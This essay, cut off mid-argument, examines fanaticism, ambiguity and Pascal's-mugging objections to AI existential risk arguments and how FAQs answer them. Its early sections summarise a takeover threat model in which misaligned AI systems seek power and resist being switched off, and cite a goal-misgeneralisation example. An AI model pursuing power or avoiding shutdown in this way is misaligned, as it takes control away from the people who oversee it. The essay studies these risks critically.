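# Fanaticism, Ambiguity and High-Risk Objections to AI Risk Arguments, and How AI Risk FAQs Answer Them

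## What the objections target

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If machines permanently took over every important human decision, that would plausibly count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Over the past two decades, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. Many of them also argue that reducing it should take priority over most other good causes.

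Some critics of AI risk arguments say that the catastrophe is very unlikely. Others don't dispute its probability but object to the reasoning that treats that probability as a reason to act.

### The argument for the risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that make and carry out plans; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems whose goals fit what people want than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so readers can assign a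 probability to each and multiply these to get an overall probability.

The argument depends most on its third and fourth premises. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour, and the system may learn something other than what they meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game. The worry is that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would find resources and freedom from being switched off useful, because they help achieve almost any goal.

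Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Proponents of AI risk arguments therefore have to show that an AI system would pursue power even if doing so would ruin humanity, not just that power would be useful to it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

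That is an objection to the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens, which people in the AI debate often call p(doom). Published estimates vary widely, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates concern somewhat different events, and only the survey figure is conditional as quoted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that other experts find the extreme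 outcomes implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the evidence researchers had by August 2026 as evidence about component capabilities, which does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Two conclusions

Even if the argument works and the risk is real, reducing it does not necessarily take priority over other good work. Someone could accept a baseline risk of 10% and still give to poverty relief, because they see no way for their money to reduce that risk. Another person could think the risk is well under 1% but that the stakes are so large that reducing it should still come first.

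Public statements tend to conflate the two. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories endorsed a fairly modest claim about priority, since the statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three. Newspaper readers might have taken it as a warning that the risk is real.

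The philosopher Nick Bostrom had gone much further in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), arguing that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of an impersonal concern for humankind. He offered this as a rule of thumb for a world where altruism is scarce and little of it can be spared for projects that do less good. Thorstad lists poverty, global health and climate change among the problems that may get less support if Bostrom is right, and notes that doubts about the speculative threat would make those causes relatively more attractive.

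Getting from the first conclusion to the second requires a way to compare a small chance of preventing an enormous loss with a good chance of doing something useful and ordinary. Nearly everyone who argues for the priority uses the same method.

### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this sum, under the name expected utility, with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has a value of 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (value 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (value 10).

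- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The rule is to choose the act with the higher total, so the walker takes the umbrella.

Suppose the values are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the rule recommends leaving it. The rule therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on their order. This lets very large stakes decide the result. The formula doesn't limit how large a value can be, and if values can grow without limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, some value is large enough to make the option that offers it score highest.

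### Three quantities

Applying the rule to existential risk involves three numbers, and much of the debate consists of people talking about different ones.

The objections target three quantities. The first is the baseline risk. The second is the chance of making a difference, meaning the probability that a given act prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third is the value gained if the catastrophe is averted, which depends on what happens afterwards.

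Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline risk is 20% and a research programme would lower it to 19.99%. The programme's chance of making a difference is then one in 10,000. If a single researcher supplies a hundredth of the programme's effect, that researcher's chance is one in a million. Someone deciding whether to join the programme should multiply the value gained by one in a million, not by 20%. The baseline risk sets only an upper limit on the researcher's chance, because no act can be more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the catastrophe was to happen. Here that limit is 200,000 times the researcher's actual chance. A risk can be very high even when a person can do nothing to reduce it, as with a volcano that is certain to erupt.

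Acts meant to reduce a risk sometimes increase it, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which well-regarded projects do so. A careful calculation would subtract the chance that a project causes a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened, and for some projects the result might be negative.

The value gained is the least discussed of the three numbers, perhaps because survival seems obviously worth a lot. That value depends heavily on who is counted.

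### Who counts

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whom Bostrom quotes at length, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much bigger, because only the second prevents all the history that might have followed.

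Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> (ten thousand trillion) more human lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>) then has an expected value of 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. He considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the same reduction is worth 80 lives in expectation. That is still worth funding if the cost is low enough, but it no longer seems to override every other priority.

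People worried about AI may leave future people out of their arguments for moral or political reasons. Some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better, so an appeal to 10<sup>16</sup> future lives will not persuade them. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that a democratic government cannot base its catastrophe policy on the best-known argument from future generations, because that argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people now living. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention than they do.

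The choice also affects which catastrophes matter most. Bostrom considers extinction and a permanent loss of potential comparably serious, since either one cuts off most of the future. Someone who counts only people alive now may see a large difference between the two, depending on whether those people die in each case.

### Where each objection lands

Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige an expected-value maximiser to pay a stranger. Critics who compare AI safety to it are objecting to multiplying probability by value, at least when the probability is minute. The case illustrates fanaticism, the general view that for any certain good, however large, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some sufficiently great good is better. Critics can cite Bostrom, who wrote that one might conclude from his figures that even the tiniest reduction of existential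 risk has a higher expected value than the certain saving of a billion lives.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with uncertain ones. A donor with this preference might choose a vaccine with a measured success rate over a safety project whose chance of helping could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, even if some average of the guesses favoured the project. The objection targets the reliance on uncertain probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Bostrom conceded early on that nobody can rigorously assign precise probabilities to the more speculative scenarios. He replied that a risk which is hard to quantify need not be negligible. That is true, but it leaves open how much weight the donor should give a number that might be wrong by a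 factor of a million.

Thorstad's other argument, in *High risk, low reward*, disputes the value gained. He accepts standard expected utility theory and, for the sake of argument, a high level of risk. He argues that if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, a humanity that survives now will probably not survive for long, so saving it is worth less. This weakens arguments that count future generations much more than arguments based on the lives of people alive today, most of whom would benefit before the later dangers arrived.

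The most common reply appears in Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, which argues that the probabilities in Pascal's mugging are astronomically small, that expected-value calculations work perfectly well for probabilities like 1%, and that reducing existential risk through AI safety is more like a 1% chance. If that 1% is one person's chance of making a difference, the reply meets the mugging charge, because the charge applies only to minute probabilities. If the 1% is the baseline risk, the reply doesn't meet the charge, because a critic can accept that figure and still object that one person's chance of making a difference is minute. The reply might help a little against ambiguity aversion, provided that even the lowest credible estimate is high enough to justify acting.

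Insisting that the probability is high does not answer Thorstad, because his argument already assumes a 20% risk this century. A defender would need to address the centuries after this one or explain why the case does not depend on them.

### Catalogs

A catalog is a list of objections to AI risk with replies, compiled by people who take the risk seriously. Lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) belong to the same family. Some catalogs are the work of one person with a wiki or a blog, and others come from organisations that want to explain AI safety to the public. Researchers write them as well, sometimes as a chapter in something longer: *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a run of short sections on stock objections such as "AI Is Just Software". The mugging charge is familiar enough to have an FAQ entry of its own, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's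 mugging?*

Catalogs matter because a newcomer with a doubt is likely to consult them first, before any journal article. They are also brief by design. A writer with only a few paragraphs for Pascal's mugging can easily mistake it for a claim that the catastrophe is improbable, and reply with an estimate of the baseline risk.

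## Pascal's mugging and the first replies, 2007 to 2015

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should live as believers because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs a finite cost on earth. A common reply to Pascal's wager is that some other possible god might punish the same behaviour infinitely, so the two cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the problem remains even when the stakes are finite.

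### The stranger's threat

A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion levels high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

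Hardly anyone would believe the stranger, but an expected-value maximiser has to assign his claim a probability. Yudkowsky did this with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts at about one in a million. If the stranger's story takes a million bits, its probability is about 10<sup>−301,030</sup>, a decimal point followed by some 300,000 zeros. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

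If that failed to persuade, the stranger could add another arrow to the number. Describing the new number might take ten more bits, which would make his story about a thousand times less credible, but the number of lives would grow by a factor with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. Because the promised payoff can grow much faster than its credibility shrinks, a maximiser who uses these probabilities pays the stranger.

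One objection is that the stranger may be just as likely to kill the people if you pay him, in which case the threat cancels out, as rival gods do in Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replied that the two tiny probabilities would have to match exactly, because any difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh every other consideration.

Yudkowsky was worried more about the design of AI systems than about charity. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a program built to act on such calculations has no instinct to override them, so a prankster could manipulate it by naming a big enough number. He had no solution and asked philosophers for one.

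Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal gives him perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability, because he doubts the man has that much money. This defence works as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. To get round it, the mugger claims magical powers and, before naming a sum, asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10<sup>−16</sup>.

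The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra happy days in return:

10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He has agreed that value has no upper limit, that each happy day is worth as much as the last, and that risk is not bad in itself. The happy days would be his own, so his decision doesn't depend on concern for strangers.

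In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that Bostrom's payoff was too small to show the problem. He was willing to put the chance that a random person could deliver it below one in 10<sup>18</sup>, which makes the offer not worth accepting. The same reply fails against 3↑↑↑↑3, the number in Yudkowsky's own version, because the probability would have to be absurdly small. This matters for AI risk because even the largest estimates of humanity's future population are far closer to Bostrom's number than to Yudkowsky's.

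### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to make the probability fall as fast as the payoff rises. If the fates of N people depend on one person's decision, very few people can be in a position to make it. Someone who knows nothing about their own place in the world should therefore put their chance of being that person at roughly 1 in N. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on the thought experiment, gives the rule as a 1 in 10<sup>n</sup> chance of being able to affect 10<sup>n</sup> people. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. The expected number of lives at stake becomes N × 1/N = 1, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger N.

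The rule may be too strict. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). His target refuses, and still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes on the order of 10<sup>100</sup> bits of evidence, more than any human brain could ever take in.

A few days later a colleague brings the same person a simple set of equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, so people alive today could affect a googolplex lives by surviving or not. The rule treats that much influence as nearly impossible, so the person has to reject the equations whatever the telescopes show. Yudkowsky called such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry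 Potter books.

Yudkowsky then found a more sensible way to apply the penalty. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability of his story rises from 1/N to 10<sup>9</sup>/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, so the target pays. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, whatever the size of N. Yudkowsky preferred this version but was uneasy about someone handing over five dollars while still believing, at odds of almost N to one, that the offer is false.

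The penalty also doesn't keep the total finite. A 1/N chance of saving N people adds one expected life to the sum, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 people adds another, and so on without end. Yudkowsky therefore added back the old penalty for complexity, so that hypotheses would contribute less as they became harder to describe. He considered this combination his best idea so far, but still thought the problem was wide open.

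Steven Kaas raised a more basic doubt in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Kaas argued that a probability should come from a model of the world, and that it seems wrong to choose a probability because it leads to reasonable-sounding decisions. Hanson's argument does supply a model, but someone might be only 99% sure of it. The penalty doesn't apply in the remaining 1%, so the mugger can make the same argument using that 1% chance.

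Yudkowsky thought the penalty did not rule out work on existential risk, which also involves claims of enormous leverage. He supposed that the reachable universe could hold about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10<sup>11</sup> humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10<sup>−68</sup>. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room on Earth. The calculation addresses the suspicion that nobody could be in so important a position, but it isn't evidence that a particular donation would help. Yudkowsky also thought it was probably a bad idea to apply the penalty to real charities.

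### Bostrom's calculation

The suspicion that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging has an obvious source in a calculation that Bostrom published in a journal in February 2013. He calculated that if there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, reducing existential risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> would be worth 100 million lives. Saving that many lives through international aid would cost $100 billion at $1,000 per life, the figure Kaas used.

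Like the mugger's offer, this argument relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff. But the mugger can raise his offer when a sceptic names a low probability, and Bostrom can't, because he calculated 10<sup>16</sup> lives from how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many people it can support. A sceptic who thinks a donation has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of preventing extinction gets an expected benefit of 0.0001 lives and can decline to donate.

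Bostrom's second calculation is closer to the mugging. He estimated that if future minds run mostly on computers, there could be at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length, and he gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right. Compared with the first calculation, the payoff is 10<sup>36</sup> times larger and its credibility is 100 times lower. The mugger wins in the same way, by raising the payoff faster than its credibility falls. Bostrom then valued a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−20</sup>, at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10<sup>20</sup>. His inputs actually multiply to 10<sup>30</sup>. He was off by a factor of ten billion, and his conclusion stays the same. That seems a good reason to distrust the method, since hardly any mistake in the inputs could change the answer.

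Both calculations also assume that somebody can cut the risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> and estimate only what that would be worth. The baseline risk of 10–20% that Bostrom reported as typical is no evidence of whether anybody can. The argument becomes a mugging when a fundraiser adds that a donation surely has at least some tiny chance of reducing the risk. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a mugging from this step. Its mugger is in a pub and wants to be bought a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act affects it, rather than on claims of magic. If that justifies buying the pint, the calculation gives no special support to AI safety research.

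### High stakes and low probability

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky objected to how people invoked Pascal in discussions of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He kept meeting the argument that cryonics would have a large payoff if it worked, so the case for it might hold even at a tiny probability, so the probability must be tiny, so there is no point in thinking about it. But it doesn't follow that the probability is tiny. Pascal's wager fails because its probability is minute and opposite payoffs are equally likely, and a large payoff isn't evidence of either problem.

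This is correct, and it answers critics who dismiss an argument as soon as they hear "billions of lives". When people apply it to AI, though, it only defends the probability of catastrophe, not the probability that one person's contribution will prevent it. His cryonics example obscures this difference because people who sign up are trying to save themselves. If the procedure has a 5% chance of working, their decision has about a 5% chance of making the difference. Someone who gives to AI safety may face a 5% risk of catastrophe and still have only a one in a billion chance of preventing it. Thornley (2026) later developed this point into a full argument in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

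Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) opens with his view that building a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of something enormous nearly always ends badly, unless the person has underestimated the odds. He illustrated the exception with the physicist Leo Szilard, who was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility, but when asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent.

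### Karnofsky's demand for evidence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the problem in 2011, having read many charities' estimates of their own effectiveness. Very effective charities are rare, so an estimate that a charity is spectacularly effective is more likely to be mistaken than an estimate that it is fairly good. He proposed treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, which is a belief, held before seeing the estimate, about how good charities usually are.

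Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger claims a benefit of X, and the claim is so rough that its standard error is also X. Bayes' theorem weights each source by its precision (one over the variance), which gives an adjusted estimate of

X / (X<sup>2</sup> + 1)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Past a certain point, bigger promises make the offer worse. A charity can avoid this by reducing the error in its estimate, preferably with several independent lines of evidence.

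Kaas wrote his 2013 reply with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded. He granted that a shaky estimate should be discounted and gave the example of an invented charity. Before any research, the chance of a modest return contributes 50 times as much expected value as the chance of a spectacular one. An analysis then finds that the return is spectacular, but this finding is only four times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The ratio therefore falls from 50:1 to 50:4, and the chance of a modest return still contributes more expected value.

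Kaas objected to the size of the discount. On Karnofsky's bell curve, a result ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10<sup>22</sup> times less likely than an average one. Kaas asked the reader to imagine a coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads in a row favor such a future by only about a trillion to one, so those people can't have started with a prior anywhere near 10<sup>−22</sup>.

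Kaas also made the calculation for people already alive. Anna Salamon, speaking at a conference on advanced AI, had estimated that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar. Compared with aid that saves a life for $1,000, the research saves more expected lives per dollar even if her estimate has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. This argument is stronger than the one from 10<sup>16</sup> future lives because it needs no astronomical payoff, but it rests on one rough estimate from a talk, the kind of evidence Karnofsky had warned about. In the discussion below his post, Kaas guessed that the figure was too high, though not by a factor of 10,000.

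He ended with the chance of making a difference. MIRI was trying to influence a single large event, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and any one dollar would probably change nothing. Kaas said the same of political campaigns and of medical research in which a few discoveries account for most of the good. The case would be different if MIRI's whole effort were almost certainly irrelevant, for instance because AI was impossible to build, but MIRI did not believe that. Yudkowsky likewise argued that a large project that either succeeds or fails always divides into tiny probabilities per dollar, and that it is Pascalian only if the project as a whole has a tiny chance of success.

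Karnofsky replied that he had never thought his adjustment defeated existential risk charities in general, only those that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own impact. He added that ordinary good deeds also have long-run effects. Bostrom had similarly written that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for its direct benefit. If so, the aid charity also has a tiny chance of affecting 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and a donor who counts such a chance only for the AI charity is making an unfair comparison.

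By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that enormous stakes neither establish nor rule out a good giving opportunity. They still disagreed about how much evidence of impact a donor should require and whether MIRI had supplied it. Karnofsky had separately argued that extra money for MIRI might do harm, and estimating the baseline risk cannot resolve that objection.

### Matthews and his critics

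The charge reached a much wider audience in August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had written sympathetically about effective altruism (the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources), attended its conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, and described it in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). When he questioned the priority given to AI, people commonly told him that even a very small chance of reducing the risk beats fighting poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> future people are at stake. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Matthews objected that this logic could defend almost anything, such as paying a wizard $10 for a spell to prevent extinction.

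Matthews then argued that if a donation cuts the odds of doom by 10<sup>−17</sup>, it saves an expected 10<sup>35</sup> lives. If it cuts them by 10<sup>−65</sup>, it saves an expected 10<sup>−13</sup> of a life and is a waste of money. He did not believe anyone could tell which figure was nearer the truth. His doubt was about the chance of making a difference, so raising the baseline risk from 1% to 50% would hardly reduce that doubt.

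*A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, posted on the EA Forum, found errors in his facts and background research that undermined major parts of his case. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, responded to Matthews's numbers in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that the argument from tiny probabilities was philosophically shaky, but said the AI risk movement didn't depend on it or use it very often. That may be true of the movement's writings, but it doesn't defend the people who had used the argument on Matthews over the weekend.

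Alexander's title points to a real weakness in the other half of the criticism, which is that it is easy to add zeros to a probability without justifying them. Putting the probability at 10<sup>−65</sup> is extraordinarily confident, since that is ten times less likely than winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery eight times in a row. Suppose, with invented and fairly pessimistic figures, that the baseline risk is 1%, that $10 billion of research would remove a hundredth of it, and that each dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 donation then cuts the risk by 10<sup>−11</sup>. Matthews's figure has another 54 zeros, and he gave no reason for them.

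On the same figures, the case for the donation depends on how many future lives the donor counts. A cut of 10<sup>−11</sup> saves 0.08 expected lives among the eight billion people now alive, while $1,000 of aid saves one life at Kaas's price. AI safety is therefore about twelve times worse than aid if the donor counts no future lives, but far better if the donor counts 10<sup>16</sup>. The result would also change if the research were less likely to work than I have supposed, or if some of it made matters worse.

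### Elections and research

Later in 2015 Robert Wiblin, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared AI safety with voting in elections and with basic research, both of which people do even though their own contribution will probably change nothing. The EA Forum page also compares work on existential risk to voting. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote is worth $3,000 in expectation. Few of us would call this a case of Pascal's mugging.

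Unlike people who appeal to p(doom), Wiblin concedes that one person's chance of making a difference is small. He asks critics to explain why a one in ten million chance is acceptable as a reason to vote but disreputable as a reason to do research, and a critic who calls every small probability a mugging has no good answer. The comparison is weaker as support for any particular project. Somebody always wins an election, past results show how often the margin is close, and voters know which candidate their vote helps. Basic research has a long record of discoveries, despite many failures. AI safety had no comparable record in 2015, and its supporters disagreed about which projects reduced the risk. Someone could accept everything Wiblin claimed about voting and still doubt that the whole field had a reasonable chance of success.

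The comparison also doesn't establish how small a chance must be before a sensible person may ignore it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that such a threshold exists because extremely small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory. Its author admitted that the choice of threshold was still a bit arbitrary.

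## Formal results on tiny probabilities, 2020 to 2026

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would deal with the mugger, but it has to fit into a complete way of ranking risky options. Papers that philosophers began circulating in 2020 show how hard that is. This is a problem for anyone who weighs the size of an outcome against its probability, even if they don't care about AI or accept expected value theory.

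Everyone sometimes accepts a near-certain loss to avoid a small chance of something much worse. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) describes a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and infect her grandfather. She is almost sure that she is disappointing her mother for nothing, but she may still be right to stay home. The puzzle is how far such reasoning can go.

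Under fanaticism, any chance of a good outcome, however small, can outweigh a guaranteed good if the outcome is good enough. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a page on utilitarianism.net, a fanatic gives up a guaranteed Utopia for a tiny chance of Mega Utopia. Most people find this absurd, but a critic who rejects an argument for AI safety because it is fanatical needs another way to rank long shots, and every known alternative also has strange results.

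### Fifty thousand swaps

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%, so after *n* swaps your ticket gives you 10<sup>*n*</sup> years with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

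| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 10<sup>4,603</sup> | about 1 in 100 |
| 13,809 | 10<sup>13,809</sup> | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so an expected-value maximiser takes all 50,000 and almost certainly dies that night. Yet it is hard to identify which swap was a mistake, because even the 4,604th, like the first, offers ten times as much life as before for a 0.1% relative cut in the chance of survival.

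Francis's *Summary* of the paper changes the prize from years of life to lives saved, so each new ticket saves ten times as many people at a very slightly lower probability. With years of life, you might deny that the later tickets are better, because nobody can want 10<sup>693</sup> years. It is much harder to say that the extra people don't matter.

### The trilemma

The numbers in the story aren't essential. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good risky options are must have at least one of three properties:

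- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, there is a finite payoff that is better at that probability than the sure one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. This holds however strictly we define "slight".
- **Nontransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

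The proof starts with any sure payoff. If a theory isn't timid, a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a chain of improvements leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last option in the chain is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

This proof does not require multiplying probabilities by values, so abandoning expected value theory is not enough to escape the problem. The same reasoning works for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

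### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Most philosophers who accepted fanatical conclusions had done so because expected value theory implied them. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for them from weaker principles. In its main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research with a probability as low as 10<sup>−100</sup> of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that you should buy the bednets, but thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications.

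Under one of his principles, Scale Independence, a gamble that is at least as good as another stays so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. Suppose someone holds that no payoff at a probability of one in a billion beats saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some payoff at that probability beats saving one life for certain, then multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 changes the ranking, which violates the principle. If no payoff at that probability beats any sure benefit, however trivial, then for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no payoff at the lower one beats even a trivial payoff at the higher one.

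Other arguments appeal to events that nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that some good lives may exist in a distant galaxy, whatever we do here. Say there is a 1% chance of 1,000 such lives. We can choose between two projects:

- The large project creates a trillion lives here in exactly the cases where the distant lives exist, so it has a 1% chance of success.
- The small project creates 1,000 lives here with a chance of 0.0001%, in cases where the distant lives don't exist.

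The large project is obviously better, since it offers far more lives at a far higher probability. With the distant lives included, the large project gives a 1% chance of a trillion and 1,000 lives, and the small one gives a 1.0001% chance of 1,000. In some case with this structure, a timid person must deny that the large project is better, because its probability is slightly lower. The verdict changes only because of people in another galaxy whom neither project affects.

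Wilkinson considers his own final argument the most compelling. It concerns the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have a great deal to discover. Suppose some long shot is no better than a safe option, as anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes say. Then add our uncertainty about how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley. If very good and very bad totals are both likely enough, then for every level of total value, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching it as the safe option does, and for some levels a higher one. The argument, as Russell reconstructs it, uses three principles:

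- **Stochastic Dominance:** an option with that advantage is better.
- **Background Independence:** adding the same known events to both options doesn't change which is better.
- **Negative Reflection:** if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it isn't better before you know the answer.

The long shot is better by Stochastic Dominance while the history is uncertain, but by Background Independence it would stop being better once the history was known, whatever it was. Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore choose the long shot today, knowing that any result of the excavations would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

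### Russell's contradictions

Russell proves that these principles contradict one another. The proof uses the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on the *n*th flip, the prize is 2<sup>*n*</sup> happy lives, so there is a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on. Each possibility adds one to the expected number of lives, so the total is infinite. Anyone who accepts fanaticism can construct a game like this that is better than every one of its prizes.

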